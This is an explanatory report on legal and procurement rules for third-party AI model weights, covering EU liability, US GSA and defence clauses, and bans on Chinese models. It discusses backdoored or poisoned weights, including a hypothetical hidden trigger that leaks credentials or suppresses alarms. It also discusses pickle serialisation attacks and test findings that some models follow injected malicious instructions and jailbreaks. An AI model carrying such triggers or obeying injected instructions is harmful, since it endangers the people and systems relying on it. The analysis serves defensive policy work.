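Someone who publishes open-source software without making money from it is not a manufacturer. But a company or foundation that gives such software sustained support, and keeps it viable for commercial use by others, is an "open-source software steward". A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It may not use the CE marking, and authorities cannot fine it.

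The original developer of the water firm's model might be a steward. According to Orrick, a company that offers free and paid versions of open-source software has a steward's duties for the free one. But free software can count as commercial if the company uses it to make money from other products or services. A developer that gives away weights and sells hosted access to the same model could fit both descriptions.

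Only an organisation can be a steward, so an individual who uploads a modified model for free has no duties under the Act. Hosting other people's files does not in itself make a hub a supplier.

### Backdoors and the duty to report

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A hidden trigger that makes the assistant leak credentials or suppress alarms fits this definition well. A tendency to misread alarms from one pumping station is probably just a quality problem, unless an attacker could exploit it.

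Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026), so it now applies to an installed version of the assistant.

The manufacturer must send the first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem. TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* describes the warning as a short form identifying the manufacturer, the product and the type of report. A second report at 72 hours gives general information and any mitigation, and the final report adds the severity, impact and corrective action. Authorities cannot fine very small and small companies for missing the 24-hour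 deadline.

A backdoor that the firm finds during testing does not trigger this duty until there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. That evidence may never appear, because a suppressed alarm can look like an ordinary mistake.

### A flooded house

Suppose a water main cracks in 2028. The assistant attributes the falling pressure to a faulty sensor and ranks the alarm last, so an engineer leaves it until morning. Water floods a nearby house and causes €40,000 of damage to its floors and furniture.

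The Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or first used commercially after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A directive does not normally give a private person a direct claim against a company, so a claimant in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on existing national law.

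Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive treats software as a product even if customers only access it remotely. Recital 13, reprinted by Lexaris, adds that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The Directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product, which is broad enough to include the weights inside the assistant. A publisher might still argue that weights are only information, which the recital excludes along with "mere source code". The household's main claim would in any case concern the assistant itself.

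| Possible defendant | Position under the Directive | The household's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The water firm | Manufacturer of the assistant, and liable for defective components it built in | Good, if the household can establish a defect |
| The uploader | Outside the Directive if they shared open-source software non-commercially | Poor, and nobody knows who they are |
| The original developer | Manufacturer of a component, if it supplied the model commercially | Possible only if the fault was already in the original model |
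| The utility | A user of the assistant | No claim under the Directive, but perhaps one under national law |
| The hub | A host of free downloads | Probably none |

If the firm were outside the EU, the household could also sue the importer or the firm's authorised representative in the EU. If the utility had downloaded the weights and built the assistant for its own use, it would be the manufacturer.

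Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for work. The utility could not use it to recover the cost of repairing the main, and a shop next door could not use it to recover the value of ruined stock. Both would have to claim under contract or other national law.

The engineer's decision to wait does not reduce what the firm owes the household. If a court found the firm liable and the utility 30% at fault, the household could still collect the full €40,000 from the firm. The firm might then recover €12,000 from the utility if national law and their contract allowed it. The firm could not rely on a disclaimer in its contract or the model's licence either, because the Directive prevents contracts from limiting an injured person's rights.

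### What the household has to prove

The household must prove that the assistant was defective, that the household suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so is evidence that it is defective. But no alarm system is perfect, so the firm could argue that one mistake within the assistant's stated error rate does not make it defective.

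The household will have no access to the alarm logs or the model, but if the household shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the firm does not comply, the court must presume that the assistant was defective.

Breaking a mandatory safety rule has the same effect if the rule is meant to prevent the kind of damage the household suffered. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help the household if an attacker had used a backdoor to hide the alarm. If the model had given a wrong answer without an attack, the AI Act's accuracy requirement would be more relevant.

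A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the household shows that the defect or link in question is likely. This could matter a great deal with a language model, since even the firm may be unable to explain the model's answer. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

One defence open to the firm is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the firm's control. A well-hidden backdoor may meet that test, because current scanners miss many kinds. But the test is objective, so it would not help a firm that simply never looked. The household could also argue that the firm could have found the fault without knowing the trigger, by testing how its copy of the model ranked similar alarms.

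### What the firm can recover

After paying the household, the firm can seek money from others liable for the same damage, but it probably has no such claim against the uploader under the Directive. The Directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can sometimes count as commercial. Even if a missing licence or unpublished source code took the model outside that exclusion, a hobbyist could argue that they never placed it on the market, which also requires commercial activity.

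An uploader who sold the altered model could count as a manufacturer, as does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen, and also creates or increases a danger. Fine-tuning could meet this test even if it used far less than a third of the original model's training computation.

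Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. Using the Commission's one-third figure for both would let most modifiers escape liability as manufacturers. Their proposed test would cover more of them because it also includes added risk as a criterion.

To recover from the original developer, the firm would have to show that the developer supplied the model commercially and that the fault was in the original. Running the same alarms through the original and the altered copy would help locate the fault. If the original also missed the falling pressure, the firm would have a reasonable case, though the developer might blame the assistant's design. If the altered copy alone missed it, the firm would probably have to bear the loss.

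The Directive also lets small software suppliers agree with an integrator that the integrator will not seek repayment from them. Such an agreement would not affect the household's claim.

### How provenance records affect the case

Tracing the fault to the uploader would help the firm very little against the household, because the firm is liable for defective components it built in. Records of what the product did are more useful. If the logs showed that the assistant had ranked the alarm correctly and the engineer had overlooked it, there might be no defect. To make that case, the firm should also be able to prove which weights were running that night.

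A bill of materials that gives the model's version as "unknown" and says nothing about its fine-tuning data would look bad in court, because it would show that the firm knew it lacked this information. Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault, so this record would not decide the household's claim by itself. It could harm the firm more if the utility sued for negligence.

A firm that keeps no records may avoid a presumption of defect for non-disclosure, because it only has to disclose evidence it has. Keeping no records would still be a poor strategy, because if the court presumed a defect for another reason, the firm would have little evidence to rebut it.

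The household has three years to sue, starting when it knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Its right to compensation normally expires after ten years. The firm should keep the exact weights, their hash and its test results for at least ten years, since the uploader's account could disappear at any time.

### Whether non-commercial publishers should be liable

The official reason for excluding non-commercial open-source software is to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to the 2022 proposal reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model earns nothing from it and cannot know that a firm will connect it to a water network. The firm chooses that use, can test the model for it and can include insurance in its price. A household harmed as a result can still sue the firm.

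However, the publisher may be the only person who knows what data went into the model. Excluding the publisher from liability removes one reason to be careful or keep records, and leaves the firm to pay for faults it may not be able to find. If the firm goes bankrupt, the household may get nothing, although member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases.

The exclusion seems right for hobbyists. Liability would probably discourage the honest ones who publish under their own names, while anonymous uploaders would still escape it. Even with the exclusion, national law on negligence or deliberate harm applies to anyone who plants a backdoor. The case for the exclusion is much weaker when a large company gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Such a company can afford to test and insure its models, and courts should be reluctant to accept that its releases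 are non-commercial.

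## US federal contracts for AI

The US agency in the water example can use its contract to demand answers about the model. Federal agencies often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that 43 agencies had signed up for GSA's AI contracts by December 2025 and that some leading models cost them $1 or less. Since 19 October 2026, new GSA solicitations for large language models (LLMs) have had to include clause 552.239-7001, on protecting government data and vetting the companies that handle it.

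### The ban on foreign components

In a December 2025 memo, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already told agencies what to ask about LLMs, focusing mainly on truthfulness and political neutrality. OMB warned agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, and accepted that a reseller may know less than the developer and depend on the developer's help. Open weights raise little concern about secrecy, but information about them may still be missing. The water firm is even worse off than a reseller because it cannot contact the person who altered its model.

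In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It required contractors to use only AI "developed and produced in the United States", which it defined by reference to an earlier OMB memo, M-25-22. It also banned components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the draft covered AI that contractors used to do the work as well as AI they supplied.

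Few contractors could have been sure they were complying with that ban. Buying from a large American company would not have ensured compliance, since some of NVIDIA's models are partly derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, note that the ban also covered open-source data and research.

The March draft also made the contractor responsible for any "service provider", meaning anyone who directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI without being a party to the contract. The water firm might therefore have been responsible for whether an anonymous uploader complied with a federal contract clause.

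The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) objected to the ban and the draft's breadth. The coalition, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, asked GSA to exempt AI that is incidental to a contractor's work or merely supports it. GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April.

### Four roles and a missing contract

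GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that it dropped the ban and instead required contractors to "maximize" their use of LLMs developed, managed and operated by companies incorporated in the US. The draft applied only where an LLM would process government data.

The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles: LLM developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. The main contractor had to pass on a separate set of terms to the company in each role, an arrangement known as flow-down. According to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the contractor also had to obtain each company's attestation that it had implemented the requirements.

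Flow-down duties could work for a closed model, because the companies involved usually have contracts with one another, but open-weight developers often have no contract with their users. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, asked GSA to exclude open-source and open-weight developers that do not host services. NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models, argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

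All three had an interest in lighter rules, but they were right about the missing contract. A contractor that could not get an attestation from its model's developer would have had to choose another model, even if it ran the first on its own servers and the developer never saw any government data.

GSA accepted much of this in the final clause, which it issued on 28 September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
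|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contractor supplies AI or uses it to do the work | An LLM processes government data, with some exceptions | The LLM is a material feature of the purchase, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise their use of US companies' LLMs | Contractors must maximise their use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
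| Suppliers further up the chain | The contractor answers for every service provider | Separate terms and attestations for four roles | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

### When the final clause applies

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it change its purchasing rules before completing a formal rulemaking. It plans to do that rulemaking later, with another round of public comments. Meanwhile, contracting officers, who manage government contracts, may add the clause to existing contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out GSA's general rules, which require "appropriate consideration" for such a change, meaning the contractor should get something in return.

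According to Mondaq (2026), GSA's AI contracting clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. The clause is automatically deleted from the contract if the contractor uses an LLM only in its own back office, or if the LLM is incidental to the product, although the contracting officer can specify otherwise, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

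The distinction between "material" and "incidental" will probably cause disputes. The June draft exempted LLMs built into common products such as word processors, whereas the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. A company that adds a writing assistant to its existing software may have to ask the contracting officer which category applies.

### Vetting suppliers and passing on the terms

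Contractors must use their best efforts to vet subcontractors that help design, develop, deploy or operate the LLM. FedScoop contrasts this with the June draft, which required only "due diligence" but applied it to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The new wording seems to require more effort but cover fewer parties.

To show that it vetted a subcontractor, a contractor can produce the subcontractor's own attestation, an existing audit or certification, or paperwork from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. These documents are reasonable evidence that a company can protect an agency's data but poor evidence about the model, since a well-run hosting company can pass an audit while serving weights that someone poisoned before it downloaded them.

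Flow-down now depends on what a subcontractor does. The contractor must pass on terms to subcontractors that carry out AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring, which are tasks listed by NIST, the US standards institute, but only to the extent that they handle government data. The final clause still mentions the four roles from the June draft but no longer defines them. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether GSA will issue new versions of the separate terms for each role.

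The main contractor keeps its own duties despite the narrower flow-down. Legal 500 warns that a company building on somebody else's LLM may have to meet the clause's requirements without controlling the model. The company therefore needs the model's provider to tell it about changes, security incidents and work done for foreign governments.

### Foreign influence and later changes

According to MeriTalk, contractors must maximise their use of systems that are developed, managed and operated in the US and protected against foreign control. They must also investigate and disclose whether anyone modified or configured the LLM at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. The purpose of the change does not seem to matter, so contractors could have to disclose a change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests to comply with another country's law, as well as one that censors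 political answers.

This disclosure is the closest the clause comes to requiring information about a model's history, but it covers only part of that history. A contractor could truthfully answer "no" even if five unknown parties had modified its model, as long as none of them worked for a foreign government.

The clause also sets deadlines for reporting later changes and problems.

| Event | Deadline |
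|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days before the change |
| The model's provider withdraws a version | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| A material change significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance | 7 calendar days |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
| Incident that may affect government data in the LLM | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates until it is resolved |

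Notice of a replacement is useful because new weights make earlier tests out of date. But if the provider changes the model without telling the contractor, the contractor may not know it has anything to report. A contractor that runs its own copy can prevent this by fixing the version, while one that rents the model needs the host to promise not to change it without notice.

The June draft would have required notice of any incident affecting a company that handled government data, whether or not the incident affected the data. The final clause covers only incidents that affect an LLM used for the contract and may harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. It would probably not cover the theft of a password to a model developer's public account by itself, but it could if the contractor then installed an altered model from that account.

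### Government tests

The government may run automated tests of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and anything else it chooses. It may also suspend use of the LLM at any time. The March draft was more specific about testing. It required contractors to provide tools for testing the system as users received it, and allowed the government to keep its tests and methods secret.

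Secret tests prevent developers from training a model to pass specific questions, but a contractor that fails one may struggle to find the fault or challenge the result. For third-party weights, the government would need to test for more than general bias and truthfulness. A water agency, for example, should test how a model handles false alarms, real leaks and attempts to extract passwords.

If the government terminates a contract for cause because the contractor failed to comply, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order's value, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. The cap might not cover other losses.

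### Why publishing the weights is not enough

FedScoop reports that the clause defines three kinds of "open" AI. Which kind applies affects whether a contractor must pass on terms about a supplier's origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control.

| Category | What it covers | Exempt from passing on the foreign-control terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | A model with published architecture, weights, code and data | Yes |
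| Open-weight model | A model with only its weights published | No |
| Open-LLM component | Other open-source components | Yes |

Open-1B, the small model that Donaghy and colleagues published with its code and training data, would probably qualify as fully open. Most well-known open-weight models would not, because their developers keep the training data private. The water firm's copy would not qualify even if the original did, because the uploader never disclosed the fine-tuning data.

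Published accounts of the clause do not explain why it treats weights-only models differently. GSA probably thought outsiders could examine a fully open model's training for foreign influence, whereas the weights alone reveal very little about who chose the data or why. The distinction is sensible if the concern is hidden behaviour, though published data can still contain poisoned documents.

The distinction makes much less sense if the worry is that a foreign government could order a company to hand over American data. That risk depends on who runs the model. A foreign developer cannot hand over data from a copy running on an agency's own servers if the copy has no connection to the developer. Publishing the training data would not change that risk.

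It is also unclear how often the missing exemption for weights-only models matters. If the flow-down requirement applies only to subcontractors that handle government data, it excludes developers who only publish weights. The exemption would then matter mainly for developers that also host their models. But GSA would also have had little reason to exempt fully open models, since their developers often never see the data either. A contracting officer could therefore infer that GSA meant the foreign-control terms to apply to developers of weights-only models. A contractor planning to use such a model should get the officer's interpretation in writing before bidding.

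### The water firm's US contract

The clause covers the water assistant if the agency buys it through GSA, because the LLM is central to the product and receives the agency's alarms directly. The clause would not apply automatically if the agency bought the assistant outside GSA.

The firm has no subcontract with the uploader, who never handles the agency's data, so it probably has no terms to pass on to the uploader. The duty to vet subcontractors may not cover the uploader either. This is much more workable than the June draft, which would have required the firm to get an attestation from the developer of a model that two unconnected people had made. However, the clause also does less to make the firm investigate the uploader than the other parties, even though the firm knows the least about the uploader.

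The firm still has to investigate foreign influence. It could check the original developer's documents and compare its copy with the original, but it could not establish why the uploader changed the model or at whose request. In its disclosure, the firm could honestly say only that it does not know. Whether that satisfies the clause probably depends on how thoroughly the firm investigated, and the agency could buy from another vendor instead.

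The firm may also have to disclose changes it made for European customers. If it adjusted the LLM to meet the EU AI Act and supplied the same version to the US agency, it may have configured the LLM "to comply with foreign government requirements", in MeriTalk's paraphrase. The firm should report the adjustment, although making a system more accurate and secure for European customers is little evidence that a foreign government controls it.

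If the firm decided to replace the anonymous copy with the original developer's file, it would normally have to give the agency 30 days' notice. It could not reasonably wait that long if it had just found a backdoor, and the clause has separate rules for emergency changes. The firm could also disconnect the assistant while the engineers continued to read the alarms directly. If the backdoor might have exposed or corrupted the agency's data, the firm would have to report an incident within 72 hours.

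When the contract ends, the firm must delete any weights it fine-tuned specifically for the agency, along with the agency's data, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. But the exact weights may be the best evidence in a later dispute about a missed alarm. Because a hash alone would not be enough, the firm should ask in advance for permission to keep a sealed copy, or ask the agency to keep one.

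An "as is" disclaimer in the model's licence also does not release the firm from its duties to the agency. The clause overrides the firm's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, and the uploader's licence was never a promise to the agency.

### Whether GSA requires a hash, signature or bill of materials

The March draft did not require contractors to supply a hash, a signature or a bill of materials, and none of the published summaries of the final clause mentions such a requirement. The draft's only mention of model weights was a statement that a rule against refusing government requests did not require anyone to alter the weights.

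A contractor can therefore comply without proving that it received the file the developer published. An agency could fill this gap by requiring in its own contract the hash of the deployed weights, the name of the base model, a list of everyone known to have changed it, and a new hash with each notice of a replacement. These requests would add little work for the water firm, which needs most of the information for its own records, but listing everyone who changed the model would be harder.

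The clause is too new to have produced much evidence of its effects, and no figures on compliance seem to be available. Counting notices would not settle whether the clause works, because a low number could mean either that contractors rarely change their models or that they miss changes made by their suppliers.

### Security rules for defence contractors

The Defense Department has its own purchasing rules, which the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 requires it to strengthen for AI. Three sections of the act are relevant to third-party weights. Section 1532 separately bans certain foreign AI based on country of origin.

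Section 1512 gave the department 180 days from December 2025 to adopt a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and serialisation attacks, such as those using pickle files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

Section 1513, which is aimed at contractors, requires a security framework for the AI that the department acquires and expressly includes model weights among the things to protect. The framework must cover tampering, theft, insider threats, and supply-chain threats such as data poisoning. The department is then supposed to add the requirements to its procurement rules. Until it does so, or writes them into a particular contract, section 1513 does not itself require contractors to run specific checks.

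Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models across the department. The act set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for establishing the team and gives it until June 2027 to develop a common assessment framework. Assessments of the department's major AI systems are due by January 2028. A shared framework could keep offices from repeating the same tests on the same model, provided they confirm they are all running the same file.

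The section 1512 policy and a progress update to Congress on the section 1513 framework were both due in mid-June 2026. It is unclear whether the department met these deadlines or set up the assessment team on time.

### Building on CMMC and NIST's controls

Congress wanted the framework for contractors to build on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks how defence contractors protect sensitive government information on their own systems. Its second level has 110 requirements from a NIST publication, on matters such as access, passwords and incident response.

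Weights downloaded from a public hub are not sensitive government information, so CMMC offers limited help in judging them. It requires contractors to scan files from outside sources for malicious code, which could catch a harmful pickle file. But a contractor can hold a valid CMMC certificate without knowing anything about its model's origin.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes measures for recording where components came from, checking software integrity and refusing components without an approved digital signature. In August 2025 NIST proposed AI "overlays", which select controls from this catalogue and adapt them to particular uses of AI, such as running an assistant or developing a model.

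The overlays could supply much of the technical detail for the section 1513 framework. For third-party weights, that might mean recording each party known to have modified them, checking the hash before loading and accepting only approved signers. But overlays are guidance, so a defence contractor would have to follow one only if the department adopted it in a regulation or contract.

The three sections of the act leave the choice of technical checks largely to the department. None directly requires contractors to supply a hash or signature for a model's weights, or a bill of materials in the G7's form. There seem to be no public data on how many defence contractors run such checks on the models they use.

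## Restrictions by country of origin

Section 1532 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 bans AI based on who developed it, regardless of what the model does or where it runs. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reprints the text. The section gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days from the act's passage in December 2025 to order the removal of "covered" AI from the department's systems and devices. It also bars contractors from using covered AI in work on defence contracts.

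### What section 1532 bans

Covered AI means any AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. It also includes AI from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake.

For other foreign developers, the section required the Secretary only to consider a ban. The Secretary may issue guidance against a "covered artificial intelligence company" whose AI poses a national security risk, and contractors must then stop using that AI too. A company is covered if it is based in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), if such a nation has unmitigated control or influence over it, or if it appears on one of two US government lists. Moonshot and Alibaba qualify because they are Chinese, but the ban applies to their models only if the Secretary has issued guidance.

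The statute defines the two terms separately and attaches the automatic ban only to the first, but some summaries describe a wider ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) includes systems from covered nations among those prohibited. The law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* also treats all these companies' products as covered AI. A defence contractor that uses Alibaba's Qwen needs to check for guidance before deciding whether the ban applies.

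The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientific research, national security testing, mission-critical work, and military operations such as counterintelligence. The department would need the testing waiver even to study DeepSeek's models.

The text does not mention derivatives made by other companies. A US company that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and sells the result to the Defense Department could argue that it developed the product itself. The ban covers "successor" AI only if DeepSeek or one of the High Flyer companies developed it. The department could reply that the product still contains DeepSeek's weights, most of them barely changed. That reply seems convincing for a compressed or lightly fine-tuned copy, but much less so for a heavily retrained model.

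Freshfields expects that the word "successor" will raise complex questions and that contractors and their suppliers will have to certify compliance. An incorrect certification could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. A supplier in the water firm's position, whose only evidence of the base model is an anonymous uploader's statement, would be certifying something it does not know to be true.

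### The order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies

A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order directly addresses derivatives. The DHS secretary signed it on 24 July 2026, but the department made it public only in October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

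Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used such products, and must report any they find within three business days. If DeepSeek had developed the base model in the water example, a civilian US agency would have to remove the assistant, even though neither the firm nor the uploader had any connection to DeepSeek. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, an agency can ask for an exception, for example because removal would affect a mission-critical function, and CISA decides whether to grant it.

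"Implementations" is a vague term. It almost certainly covers products that run on DeepSeek's weights. It might also cover models that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers, or software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help.

### What the House inquiry found

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China want much broader restrictions. On 29 April 2026, they opened a joint inquiry with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the committees asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them, and what they had discussed with the developers.

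DoorDash drew attention to itself when its co-founder Andy Fang wrote on 6 July that the company's code reviewer sent simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, the company said this pairing cost less than its previous all-Anthropic set-up and performed better in its own tests. The committees wrote to DoorDash later that month.

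| Company | Chinese models | Purpose | Hosting or controls it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen | Customer support | Only approved service providers based in the US |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as the base of Composer 2 | Coding | Access to Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI |
| DoorDash | Several families, including Kimi K2.6 | Code review, among others | Hash checks, secure file formats, overlapping guardrails |

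According to Outlook India, Airbnb said its AI ran overwhelmingly on US-origin models. All three companies told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

DoorDash also said that it treated its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. This is the most important control for a foreign model, because neither a hash check nor a secure file format reveals what Moonshot trained the model to do. As Uren (2026) points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, it would be just as useful with an American model.

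The committees' report, published on 20 November, argues that Chinese models are already widespread in the American economy and hard to track, because someone can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares this with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

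The evidence of harm is weaker. Yeni Şafak notes that the report did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies. This is only mildly reassuring because three companies are a small sample and a subtle fault could go unnoticed. The committees found that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in these models' behaviour, but Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because the same could be true of any AI system.

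Some of the report's most alarming examples concern attackers. It cites NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far, and describes breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These examples are good reasons to improve defences, but they do little to support a purchasing ban, because criminals can download the same weights regardless of which models American agencies and companies use.

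### The twelve recommendations

The report makes twelve recommendations, which have several different aims.

| Aim | What the committees want |
|---|---|
| Restrict use | Ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work; remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure; stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
| Trace models | Set standards for identifying a model's origin; create an AI bill of materials |
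| Assess and report | Evaluate Chinese models systematically; share intelligence on AI threats; have CISA coordinate incident reports and an independent board investigate serious cases |
| Build alternatives | Fund a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing and federal demand; make US models easier to obtain abroad |
| Protect US models | Act against unauthorised copying of their capabilities; examine sales of American training data to Chinese laboratories |
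| Coordinate | Agree common standards with allies; avoid excessive regulation |

Restrictions by country of origin depend on the measures for tracing a model's origin. A ban on Chinese-developed models would be easy to apply to a product sold under Alibaba's name. For an assistant like the water firm's, a federal buyer would first need a reliable record of the base model, and a bill of materials can't provide one if the uploader lied about which model was used.

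The committees would also have to decide how much Chinese ancestry makes a model Chinese. Cursor says that about a quarter of the computation used for Composer 2 came from Kimi. Composer 2 would count as Chinese under a rule that covered any model with a Chinese ancestor, but as American under a rule based on who did most of the training. The same dispute could arise over the clause in which the GSA asks contractors to maximise their use of US systems.

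Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Both chairmen are Republicans, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold the House majority from January 2027. The new majority may still take up some of the ideas, since both parties support tighter controls on chip sales to China.

The inquiry may already have influenced one company. Cursor told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That wording does not commit it to a date.

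### The plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

In the same week as the committees' report, Reuters said Trump administration officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The aim was to discourage its use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, cited three unnamed people and could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

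Disclosure would cost less than a ban and leave customers to decide. But it would work worst when a company doesn't know its model's ancestry, which is when disclosure is needed most. Customers who read only "we use Qwen" would not know whether their messages went to Alibaba or stayed on an American server. The government might also have had to post a notice, since Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

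### A hosted service and a downloaded file

Where a model runs determines which of the risks apply.

| Risk | Service hosted by a Chinese developer | Weights on the user's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government obtains users' data from the developer | Yes | No, unless other software sends the data out |
| Flaws in the developer's app | Yes | No, if the user doesn't install the app |
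| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes | Not for a copy the user already has |
| A backdoor or slanted answers | Yes | Yes |
| Weak resistance to malicious instructions | Yes | Yes |

Most of the reasons DHS gave for its order concern the hosted service. They include servers in China, the collection of personal details at sign-up, and prompts that could carry sensitive information to the Chinese government. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. According to International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, the research it cited had found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is not evidence about the weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

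The order nevertheless requires agencies to remove third-party products built with DeepSeek, including any that run entirely in the United States. The case for removing those products has to be based on how the model behaves.

The best-known official comparison, published in September 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). In simulated tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading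 Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

These weaknesses would remain even if a company ran the model itself. The first weakness matters a great deal for an assistant that reads outside text, where an attacker could hide instructions. Arghire reported that Qwen3-Coder tends to write more hackable code for a US defence contractor, and running the model in-house would not remove that tendency either.

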